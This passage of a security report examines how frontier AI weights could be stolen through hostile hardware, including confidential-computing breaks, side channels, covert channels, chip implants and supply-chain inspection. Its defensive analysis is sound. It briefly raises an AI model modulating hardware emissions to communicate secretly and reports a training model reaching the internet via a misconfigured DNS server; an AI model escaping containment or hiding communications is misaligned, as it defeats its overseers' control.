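| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and control of the server's software | About $50 | Read protected memory on Intel; defeated attestation on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | The same | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The same | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and keys from AMD's protected machines; passed NVIDIA's check without protection |
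| DDRop (2026) | The same | Low, according to its designers | Interfered with protected machines on Intel and AMD; forged attestation on Intel |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the server's software | None | Read and changed protected memory on AMD; forged attestation |

An earlier attack, HyperTheft, was aimed at stealing a model, which none of these teams set out to do. In 2024 it extracted a model's weights from a protected area by observing the ciphertext, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline of such attacks.

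These attacks are surprisingly cheap. Earlier research had estimated that equipment for tapping server memory cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on confidential computing had argued that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. DDRop's board works at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

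Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products do not promise to stop physical tampering. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel's older technology for personal computers could detect altered or outdated data, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped those checks to protect a terabyte on a server, which created the weakness.

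These replies are somewhat inconsistent with NVIDIA's documentation. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on the server's memory as a goal of NVIDIA's system, but Intel's or AMD's processor has to provide that protection. An operator who read only NVIDIA's paper could reasonably have expected to be safe from TEE.fail.

### When the supplier is the attacker

The vendors' position makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security, but it is much less helpful to an operator who trusts its own security and distrusts a hardware component. The maker of a motherboard or memory module has physical access to it before the operator does, and guarding the hardware afterward can't undo that access. Confidential computing, as Intel and AMD now sell it, therefore offers no firm protection against the makers of the parts around the processor.

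The published attacks don't show that a hostile part would be enough by itself. In all four that used an interposer, the researchers also controlled the server's software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms this for DDRop. An operator who strictly controls that software still has a barrier. The interposers were also separate boards that an inspector could find, and nobody has publicly reported one built into a server at the factory.

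All five attacks in the table target the server's processor or its memory, which supports the SL5 draft's goal of not relying on the processor for security. If the accelerator protected itself, an attacker would have to break into a chip package instead of tapping a memory module. The operator would still have to trust the accelerator's maker and the factory that produced the chip.

An attacker can also steal an attestation key from a machine they own and use it anywhere. A developer that accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor could then send its weights to an impostor, even if nobody has touched its own servers. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of processors known to be in secure places and accepting reports only from those. Most of the systems they attacked were open blockchain networks that anyone could join, where keeping such a list is difficult. An AI developer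 with its own data center can do it easily because it knows which processors it bought.

An encrypted connection can also end at the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary web encryption. A client could verify a legitimate server and then send its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Attestation shows what software a machine runs, but not where the machine is or who controls the building.

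### Two encryptors in series

Links between buildings need more protection, because the operator cannot guard all of the fiber. Operators usually protect these links with network encryptors, boxes that encrypt everything leaving a site and decrypt everything coming in. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two on every link, one after the other and from different manufacturers. They take this from the NSA's "Rule of Two", which the agency applies when commercial products protect classified data.

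The first box encrypts the data, and the second encrypts the result again with its own keys. The first box handles plaintext, but everything it sends toward the fiber has to pass through the second, which never receives plaintext. If one box has a flaw or a backdoor, an eavesdropper on the fiber still has to break the other's encryption. In the case of the altered Juniper firewalls of 2015, for example, a second encryptor from another company would have left the eavesdropper with ciphertext.

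The rule assumes that the two encryptors fail independently. The draft asks for different manufacturers, but two manufacturers can use the same chip or software library, as competing server brands do with AMI's BMC firmware, so a careful buyer would have to ask what is inside each encryptor. Rival companies in the same country may also answer to the same government. The draft does not require different countries, and for an American developer worried about China, two American encryptors would probably be enough. A developer in a third country might prefer one American and one Chinese encryptor, since the two governments are unlikely to cooperate.

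Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. They would avoid such links for the weights themselves and make large transfers between weight enclaves on encrypted physical media.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

For the most sensitive models, *AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing confidential computing with a device it calls a secure weight module. The module would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights.

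Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys in a similar way, using hardware security modules that sign and decrypt data without revealing the key. But those modules contain fairly simple circuits, whereas a secure weight module would need roughly the computing power of a GPU.

The module would differ from confidential computing mainly in requiring the operator to trust fewer components. *AI Security Priorities* counts dozens of components in even the most advanced confidential computing systems, and a failure in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Its memory would have one area for the weights, which the operator could write only once, and another for requests and results, with fixed pathways between them. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. Because the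 module would be much simpler than a GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties.

Nobody has built a complete module, and *AI Security Priorities* estimates that production is several years away. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. RAND's 2024 report already included the idea, and two of its authors told SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that hardware of this kind was among the measures that could take five years.

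The module would also leave two large gaps. It would protect weights only during inference, because its write-once store cannot hold weights that change at every training step. It also would not prevent distillation, in which someone with enough access to a model's answers trains an imitation of it. *AI Security Priorities* suggests giving less detailed answers, adding noise to them and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but describes the problem as unsolved.

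*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth, and puts neither among the ten most cost-effective areas. That seems about right for the module, which is a reasonable long-term investment for a government or a very large developer but is of no use to anyone choosing equipment this year.

### Keys, endpoints and stopped traffic

If a link is encrypted, an observer that just records the traffic can learn only what its size and timing reveal. This rules out most of the switches, cables and optical transceivers in a cluster, including the disputed Chinese transceivers, as a means of stealing the weights.

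The keys then become the best target. NVIDIA's system uses 256-bit keys, which are only 32 bytes long, so a limit on outgoing data that would make stealing terabytes of weights take years would delay the theft of a key by less than a second. The thief also needs the ciphertext, so encrypted checkpoints and backups need protection too, particularly if the operator seldom changes the keys. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping keys in protected hardware and requiring two people to approve sensitive operations that use them. The supplier of that hardware needs closer scrutiny than the supplier of the switches.

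Encryption does not protect the weights from an endpoint device that legitimately holds the plaintext. A hostile accelerator could decrypt the weights as intended, then encrypt a second copy for someone else. The switches would carry that copy like any other traffic, and the operator's monitoring tools could not read it.

Encryption also does not keep traffic moving, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service. The Rule of Two slightly increases the risk of an outage, because the link fails if either encryptor fails. An operator could install spare encryptors, but each spare must also block traffic when it fails instead of letting it through unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to arrange this.

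## What can still leak through side channels?

Even unbroken encryption leaves side channels, which are unintended signals from which someone can infer what a device is processing. These include the size and timing of its messages, the time it takes to compute, the power it draws and the weak radio waves it emits, all of which can vary with the data.

Power draw and radio emissions carry information because a chip's transistors use energy when they switch, and the number that switch depends on the values in the calculation. Timing carries information when a program takes longer on some inputs than others. Two programs that use the same memory or link also slow each other down, so one can detect the other's activity by timing its own work.

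A hostile component may be well placed to observe these signals. Packet sizes and timing stay visible to a switch, a power unit can measure current, and a baseboard management controller (BMC) routinely reads temperatures and voltages. However, researchers have mostly tested other attackers, such as a second customer on the same machine or someone with an antenna, so most of their results apply to components only by analogy.

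### What users ask

The attacker in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), who records encrypted traffic between a chatbot and its users, is the closest match to a hostile switch. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption does not hide the size of each piece. The two Microsoft researchers used classifiers to try to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated ones. For 17 of the 28 commercial models tested, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a scale that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms.

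They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an eavesdropper could still find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations for 17 models, with no false alarms. They projected this from fairly few unrelated questions and tested only one topic. Even so, a tool that finds one in ten dissidents and is almost never wrong would be very useful to a government looking for them.

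A compromised switch or optical transceiver on the data center's outside connection could record the same traffic, which would reveal information about the users but nothing about the weights.

### Which model is running, and how busy it is

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can identify language models from the power and temperature readings of a shared GPU, without physical access. The attack identified the model's family in over 89 percent of cases on average, and its hyperparameters (the numbers that describe its design) in all cases. A BMC receives similar readings, though they may not be detailed enough for this attack. The architecture alone is of modest value to an attacker, but attacks on the weights often assume that the attacker already knows it.

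Other attacks reveal what a neighboring program is doing. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) examines the NVLink connections between GPUs in one server. A program on one GPU could identify which of 18 applications was running on another, with a score of up to 97.8 percent. On Google's cloud, where the two GPUs belonged to separate virtual machines, the program could tell which 3D character the other GPU was drawing, with a score above 88 percent. The team tested P100s and V100s, which are several generations old, and did not test the switches that now connect larger groups of GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes current B300 systems in which customers share such switches, with each customer getting a partition of one switch fabric that serves eight GPUs.

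Partitions inside a GPU can also leak information. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) suggested NVIDIA's hardware partitioning as a defense against customers spying on each other. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh tested this defense in *PAGE404* (2026) on the GH200, a data center module that combines a CPU and a GPU. From one partition, they identified the language model running in another with roughly 90 percent accuracy and estimated the length of its prompts with an average error of 4.6 tokens (word fragments).

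NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The first point is fair, since a prompt's length reveals little about its contents. The second does not seem to apply, because the attack does not need a shared link.

Even customers with separate GPUs may share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this shared memory to infer the length of a neighboring model's answers, and the estimates had a 0.99 correlation with the true lengths. The attack also detected refusals with up to 95.5 percent accuracy, provided that the model's refusals were shorter than its other answers. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the full attack worked on only about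 two thirds of fresh runs. It failed against a production serving system that used main memory in short bursts, so large commercial services may be less exposed than these figures suggest.

Power equipment gives a less detailed view. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) proposes that outside auditors clip a current probe to a GPU's power supply to identify its workload. It cites earlier research that reliably detected training from one reading per second of the GPU's own sensors, as long as the operator was not trying to hide it. A hostile power unit would have much the same access as the auditor's probe, and could probably reveal when a training run starts and stops.

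### Keys and weights

Attackers have repeatedly recovered full 128-bit keys for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, by timing GPUs, according to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026). They need timing measurements and either known inputs or the encrypted output. These attacks target encryption that runs as an ordinary program on the GPU, so they do not show that the dedicated key store the SL5 draft requires inside each accelerator would leak the same way.

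*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a private key by corrupting the GPU's memory, not through a side channel. A program running on the same workstation GPU recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Each key was short-lived, so a success would expose only one connection.

Actual weights are much harder to get. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered some from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They had the device open on a bench with a radio probe next to the chip. They extracted 9,564 parameters from the Jetson Nano, all from the first two layers of an image-recognition model, and 316 from the newer Orin Nano. Recording the Jetson Nano's emissions took ten days, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. They judged that a state would have enough computing resources to extract a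 full model, though they did not.

That judgment now looks too pessimistic about defenders' prospects. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements of a chip's power draw. The attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover an AES key, but 5,000 to make an approximate copy of an 8-layer image model and 20,000 for an 11-layer model. For a 21-layer model, 200,000 recordings were not enough.

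Recovering weights is difficult because of the arithmetic as well as the number of weights. A good cipher scrambles its data thoroughly, so a wrong guess at the key soon becomes obvious. A neural network discards detail, and its deeper layers vary less from one input to the next. It also rounds its sums, so two different weights often give the same result. Qaiss and colleagues tested a trained model instead of random weights and added noise similar to that in BarraCUDA. From 12 million recordings, they recovered about a third of the weights in the first layer and under 2 percent in the second.

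In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected signals related to the weights of a billion-parameter language model from one meter away and through glass. The model was running on an RTX 4090 gaming card. After two million recordings, they could narrow down the value of a single weight, but only if they already knew the seven before it. They say exploiting this leak is not yet practical.

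A thief does not always need all the weights, however. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and Kraken points out that only those would be worth stealing. Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering even a few layers reduced the data needed to train an imitation. These shortcuts help most against small or adapted models, and much less against a frontier model whose weights are all secret.

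### How far this is from a frontier model

BarraCUDA's 9,564 parameters would be about one part in 100 million of a hypothetical model with a trillion weights. At six minutes per weight, the analysis alone would take a million computers more than 11 years.

Even this calculation understates the attacker's difficulty, because it treats every weight as equally easy to recover. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, and GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 96 layers. A frontier model also runs on many accelerators, each with far more processing units than a Jetson board, and the attacker would need sensors near every accelerator. These attacks depend on knowing the inputs, which is harder on a busy server that mixes requests from many users. During training, the weights change at every step, so the attacker could not combine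 millions of recordings of the same value.

An encryption key is short and stays the same for as long as it is in use, so an attacker can keep measuring until they have the whole key. A leak too slow to extract the weights themselves can therefore still let an attacker decrypt an encrypted copy of them.

Transmission speeds differ in the same way. Several of these teams also built covert channels, in which a program that already has a secret passes it to another program by deliberately causing delays. The times below are calculated from the speeds these channels reached, without accounting for errors.

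| Covert channel | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate GPUs, shared main memory (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Partitions of one GPU (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |
| GPUs joined by NVLink (Zhang and colleagues) | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 3.6 years |

### Emission security and shielded racks

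Governments have long worried about radio signals from equipment that handles secrets. The standards that limit these emissions, usually called TEMPEST, require less shielding when eavesdroppers are kept farther away. Interelectronix's *shielding standards* explains that equipment in NATO's Zone 2 can have weaker protection because the equivalent of 100 meters of open air separates it from an eavesdropper. The strictest level assumes an attacker about one meter away, according to a rack maker's guide, *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*.

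For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would put the machines that process the most sensitive weights in shielded racks inside the already shielded rooms. The racks would have to reduce signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, letting out only one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Moving an antenna 100,000 times farther away in open air would weaken the signal equally, so the racks would be like moving Kraken's antenna from one meter, where it worked, to 100 kilometers. The draft also calls for the racks because an advanced AI model might vary its own hardware's emissions to communicate secretly.

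ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) advertises a full-height rack with up to 100 decibels of shielding at 10 gigahertz. Fitting one around a dense AI system is harder, because every power cable, fiber and cooling pipe needs an opening that does not let signals through. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks inside an already shielded room need the full 100 decibels. Less might be enough to protect the weights, because the published radio attacks on them are weak, but the case for strong shielding is better where the equipment handles keys.

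Shielding a rack does not protect against a sensor inside it. A hostile power unit or network card would be inside the shielding with the accelerators, possibly within centimeters of them. The shielding would stop it from sending its measurements out by radio, but it could still send them over the rack's network cables. Shielding also does not stop attacks through shared memory or packet timing, which do not involve radio. No public research shows an ordinary server component secretly recovering weights in this way, and the BarraCUDA results suggest that it would be very difficult even with a probe in the best position. A key is a more realistic target for such a component than the weights.

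### Which measure helps against which channel

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated hardware | Spying by other customers through shared GPUs, links or memory | Hostile components in the operator's own machines |
| Distance | Radio reception from outside | Sensors on the premises, and signals on cables |
| Shielding | Radio signals leaving the rack or building | Sensors inside, packet sizes and timing |
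| Padding and grouping of messages | Inference from the size and timing of traffic | Part of the pattern, unless all traffic looks the same |
| Filtered power | Fast signals on the power lines | Slow changes in power draw |

Dedicated hardware is probably the best value, and a developer with its own cluster already has it. For operators who must share a server, Song and colleagues found that giving each customer a separate memory controller almost eliminated the leak they studied. Confidential computing is not a substitute. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet systematically studied how language models leak through side channels inside the protected areas it creates.

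Padding adds meaningless data so that messages of different lengths look alike. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy packets. Each defense made their attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Sending data at a constant rate, with filler when there is no real data, would hide more but waste capacity and slow down answers.

Power filters have a similar gap. Power Systems Design, a trade publication, describes a filter that passes frequencies up to 50 hertz, which carry the building's electricity, and blocks those above 10 or 100 kilohertz. This removes the fast fluctuations that might reveal a key, but not the much slower rise in consumption when thousands of accelerators start a training run. Anyone with access to the building's supply could see that rise on a meter.

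## Can testing and inspection show that a component is safe?

Encryption and shielding limit the information a hostile component can obtain. An operator would need less of both if inspectors could show beforehand that the component was safe. The longest public attempt to do this began in 2010, when government-vetted analysts in Banbury, England, started examining Huawei's telecom equipment.

### The British evaluation center

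Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre to manage the risk of having Huawei equipment in British networks. Huawei owned the center, but permanent staff needed the same security clearance as Britain's intelligence staff. They had access to Huawei's source code, the human-readable text of its programs, and could build copies of the operators' networks for testing. The center had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

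An Oversight Board began supervising the center in 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The members agreed unanimously on the later reports, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticism in them.

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board advised that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The centre's analysts had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and programs that an outsider could crash with a malformed message.

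Inspectors found even more flaws in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. One was so serious that Huawei may not have received the full details until after British operators had time to protect themselves. When Huawei fixed a group of critical flaws in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major one.

The analysts also had trouble confirming that the source code they read matched the software on the devices. A device runs a binary, the machine-readable file built from source code. Unless inspectors can rebuild an equivalent binary from the code they have read, a supplier could show them clean code and ship something else. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier work and outdated tools, some of which could produce different output from the same input. By the 2019 report, the center had a repeatable build of only one product, and no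 British operator could install that version.

This improved in 2019, when the center matched eight builds, and Huawei promised matching code for everything it sold to British carriers from December 2020. But a match shows only that the inspectors have the right code. The board warned that a match is not evidence of the code's quality or security.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects the analysts found, but that judgment does not rule out an implant they missed. Because the center could not match most of the code to the products, it could not exclude a hidden function in the shipped version. However, the board's stated reasons for limiting its assurance were bad engineering and the lack of a credible plan to fix it, not signs of spying.

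Huawei emphasized the finding on state interference in its reply, *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). It also noted that the level of assurance was essentially unchanged from 2018 and pointed to a program to improve its software engineering. Huawei had proposed spending $2 billion on the program over five years, a figure the board called "no more than a proposed initial budget". In the mailing-list post *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020), the American digital rights activist John Gilmore described the flaws as typical of the whole industry. He may be right, but the board's reports cover only Huawei, so they cannot be used to rank it against its rivals.

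Inspection also depended on the supplier's cooperation. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that in 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, although the delays did not disrupt the work. A contractual matter limited the government's choice of products for the center to test. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the center reported that year, but the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's products.

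American sanctions then led Huawei to replace American-designed parts, and the center expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence in the modified products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some of these products because it doubted it could provide enough assurance.

The center was good at finding flaws, but it could not show that the equipment was safe, even with source code, vetted analysts and a government that could put pressure on the supplier. An AI developer buying network switches will rarely have all three. The same is true of a Chinese developer buying American switches.

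### Looking inside chips

Reading source code cannot reveal an extra circuit in a chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether examining the chip under a microscope could reveal one. They used four chips from different manufacturing generations. They could not alter the finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files. The others then looked for mismatches between the chips and the files, without knowing where the changes were.

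Researchers milled and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the chip's lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell, a small block of logic, with the design. Each design contained ten changes.

| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
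| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The 517 false alarms amount to about one cell in 6,600, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the smallest chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023).

These are good results, but they are hard to extend to an AI accelerator. The area examined on the 28-nanometer chip was slightly under one square millimeter. At the same speed, examining a hypothetical 800-square-millimeter accelerator chip would take one microscope more than three years, and the chip's smaller features would require sharper images. Using more microscopes would reduce the time, but the process would still destroy the chip.

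An attacker could also defeat the comparison by swapping cells that look alike but do different things. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a better matching method and found all 40 of the original changes. But they also found pairs of cells with different functions that were indistinguishable by their measure, five on the 28-nanometer chip and one each on the 40- and 90-nanometer chips. The cells looked alike largely because of the standard cells the designers had used, so sharper images of the same kind would not necessarily help.

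Dorschel and colleagues also showed that an attacker could swap these lookalike cells to give every program on a small processor access to protected memory. The attacker would need to alter the design files on their way to the factory or inside it. The team tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. More expensive imaging might reveal some of these swaps, and designers can avoid the lookalike cells with little overhead. But the team considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. They think no practical defense exists against a factory that can change anything.

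Designers can also try to make chip layouts harder to insert Trojans into. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024) describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers. Even the best-optimized layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Both imaging studies assume that the original design is trustworthy. That assumption suits a company that designs its own chip and distrusts the factory. An operator who buys a finished network card usually does not have the chip's design. If the card's designer is the suspected adversary, a match between chip and design would only confirm that the factory built what the adversary wanted.

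### When only a few units are altered

Because detailed inspection destroys the part, a buyer can examine only a sample. Sampling works reasonably well if every unit has the same implant, but badly if someone has altered only a few units for a chosen customer.

Suppose a cluster has 18,500 optical transceivers, roughly the number that one of NVIDIA's GB200 clusters needs, and ten of them contain an implant. If the operator takes apart 100 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is about 5 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the operator would have to destroy about 4,800 transceivers. The inspectors would also have to recognize the implant when they saw it.

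X-rays and electrical tests leave the part intact, so an operator can use them on many more units. They are better at finding an added component than a few changed cells within a chip, and they cannot rule out malicious firmware.

### What a firmware signature proves

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) describe how to protect a computer's firmware against unauthorized changes, detect any that happen, and recover from them. A device that follows the guidelines checks an update's signature before installing it, checks its firmware again when it starts, and can restore a good copy if the check fails.

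The checks begin with a root of trust, a small part that the device relies on without checking. The root of trust verifies the first piece of firmware, which can verify the next. A server needs more than one root of trust, because its disks, network cards and management controller may all have their own processors and firmware. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* gives the example of a disk controller that may need its own chain of checks. Manufacturers can get these checks wrong, as Supermicro did with faulty signature checks that took three rounds of patches to repair.

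Two industry projects try to make chip designs and firmware easier for outsiders to examine. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust inside a chip, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anyone can study the design, though they still have to trust that the factory followed it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, has a program in which approved outside firms review a manufacturer's firmware. Each review summary includes a digital fingerprint of the version examined, so an operator can check that its devices run that version.

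Outside review is more useful than a signature against a hostile manufacturer, because the manufacturer can also sign malicious firmware. A reviewer who reads the code may find a hidden function, but has the same difficulty as the British center in confirming that the code matches the product. The operator must also refuse unreviewed updates, which can leave a known flaw unpatched for longer.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies heavily on the manufacturer here. It would have accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and check the signature with keys placed in the chip at the factory.

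### Supplier controls in the SL5 draft

Under the draft, operators would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They would check that the server cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation works, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned code. These are sensible tests of features that the buyer ordered. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the chip has no extra function, because an implant can stay inactive until it receives a particular signal.

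Critical hardware would also be physically inspected with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterward. Repeat inspections could reveal tampering that happened after delivery. Suppliers would have to pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors, and operators would look into companies as far as five steps up the supply chain. A contract gives an honest supplier reasons to be careful, but it will not deter a state that has compelled a supplier to help it.

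Thiergart and colleagues also call for several suppliers where feasible, which protects against shortages and against one company's flaw disabling everything. But using several suppliers can make theft easier, because each one is another company that an adversary could infiltrate, and infiltrating one may be enough. Buying half of the switches from each of two companies doesn't add a second barrier the way the two encryptors in series do, because data doesn't have to pass through both companies' equipment.

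The draft acknowledges that these measures have limits, warning that an attacker who can change a chip during manufacture can "install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". It recommends that chip companies use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and assembly, which again relies on the chip company. For parts whose supply risk is unacceptable, it suggests custom development. It also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry program for vetted chip suppliers, but private companies generally cannot use it unless they are working for the government.

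The draft refers readers to NIST's SP 800-161, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risks from suppliers, for most of the detail. Ten of the draft's 14 controls on acquisition and the supply chain consist mainly of an instruction to apply that guide, with a short summary of what to cover. Reusing an established guide is reasonable for a first version, but the draft does not explain why general supplier management would stop the most capable states. Its open questions on supply chain security concern harmful training data and omit hardware implants, which seems a serious omission given the draft's own warning.

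### Lists of parts

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a device and, ideally, who made each one. A software bill of materials does the same for programs and code libraries. When researchers disclosed the 2025 flaw in AMI's management firmware, an operator with good bills of materials could have searched those lists for affected servers instead of asking each manufacturer.

Even manufacturers can lose track of what is in their products. Huawei used another company's operating system and did not notice that mainstream support for it would end while the products were still in use. Huawei and the operators began to fix the problem 18 months after the NCSC pointed it out. By the end of 2019, they had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards in Britain. A year later, a quarter of the boards still needed attention.

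The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks for comments on requiring both kinds of list for communications equipment. It also bars new approvals for many devices that contain logic chips from companies on the Covered List, which is hard to enforce without knowing what is inside a device.

A bill of materials is useful even though no supplier will list its own implant, because an inspector can compare the device with the list. The undocumented radios that Reuters reported in Chinese inverters were ambiguous partly because manufacturers often leave harmless parts out of their documents. If a manufacturer had signed a complete list, an unlisted radio would make that declaration false, and the buyer could reject the equipment without proving what the radio was for. The list helps much less when a listed chip contains a hidden circuit.

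### Does AI change the odds?

The board wrote in 2020 that the British analysts could not have examined Huawei's equipment effectively without automated tools to scan all of it. In 2019, Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station software to four British operators, and the center had to analyze different code for each operator. AI models that can read large programs should make such analysis much cheaper, and a buyer could use them to compare every new update with the previous one.

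AI can also help inspectors analyze a binary without the source code. That would make them less dependent on the supplier and partly avoid the matching problem, provided they can extract the firmware from the device in readable form. AI has probably improved inspectors' chances of finding ordinary flaws and crude backdoors, such as a hidden password.

But attackers can use the same models to find flaws in equipment that operators have already installed, and they need only one exploitable flaw. A supplier preparing an implant can also test it with the available tools and revise it until the tools detect nothing.

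AI is less likely to help with chips. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggested in 2023 that machine learning might catch the three changes they had missed, but Dorschel and colleagues have since caught them without it. A better model also cannot distinguish the cell pairs that look identical, because the images lack the necessary information. Inspectors would need a different kind of image or an electrical test that triggers the difference, and they would still need a design they could trust.

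## Which kinds of separation would keep the weights in?

An operator that cannot prove its components are trustworthy can still arrange its networks so that a stolen copy of the weights has no way out. The options range from a software setting on a shared switch to a site with no outside network connection.

### From virtual networks to an air gap

| Separation | Hostile component it defeats | Hostile component it does not defeat |
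| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual networks on shared switches | A device on another virtual network, such as a cooling controller | The shared switch |
| Separate switches | A switch on the less trusted network | A device attached to both networks |
| Separate rooms or buildings | A sensor or short-range radio in equipment outside the room | Anything inside the room |
| No outside connection | Any component that needs the network to receive orders or send data out | A component with its own radio, or one programmed in advance to do damage |

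A virtual network is a group of machines that a switch treats as if they were on a switch of their own. The switch labels each packet with its group's number and delivers it only within that group. This costs almost nothing, and an administrator can rearrange the groups in minutes. It prevents a compromised cooling controller or server in one group from sending packets to machines in another. But a hostile switch can deliver packets to other groups regardless of their labels, and an intruder who logs in as the switch's administrator can change the labels.

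Software separation can also fail through a simple mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that on September 20, 2026, a model OpenAI was training got onto the internet through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates web names into addresses. No hostile component was involved, but one on the same network could probably have used the same opening.

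With separate switches, no cable joins the two networks, so changing a setting can't connect them. A hostile switch that serves the offices or the cooling plant never handles the weights. The weak points are devices connected to both networks, such as a storage system with a network card in each. A hostile switch among the accelerators can still read any plaintext that passes through it, but it needs one of these shared devices to get a copy out.

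NIST's general catalog of controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, lists separate racks in one room, separate rooms and separate locations as options for physical separation. A wall makes it harder to plug a cable into the wrong network, limits who can touch the machines, and keeps suspect batteries and pumps away from the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the most sensitive machines need their own rack, room or building. Separate racks with separate cabling probably provide most of the protection that physical separation offers against theft over the network, while separate rooms and buildings matter more against theft by radio or by people on site.

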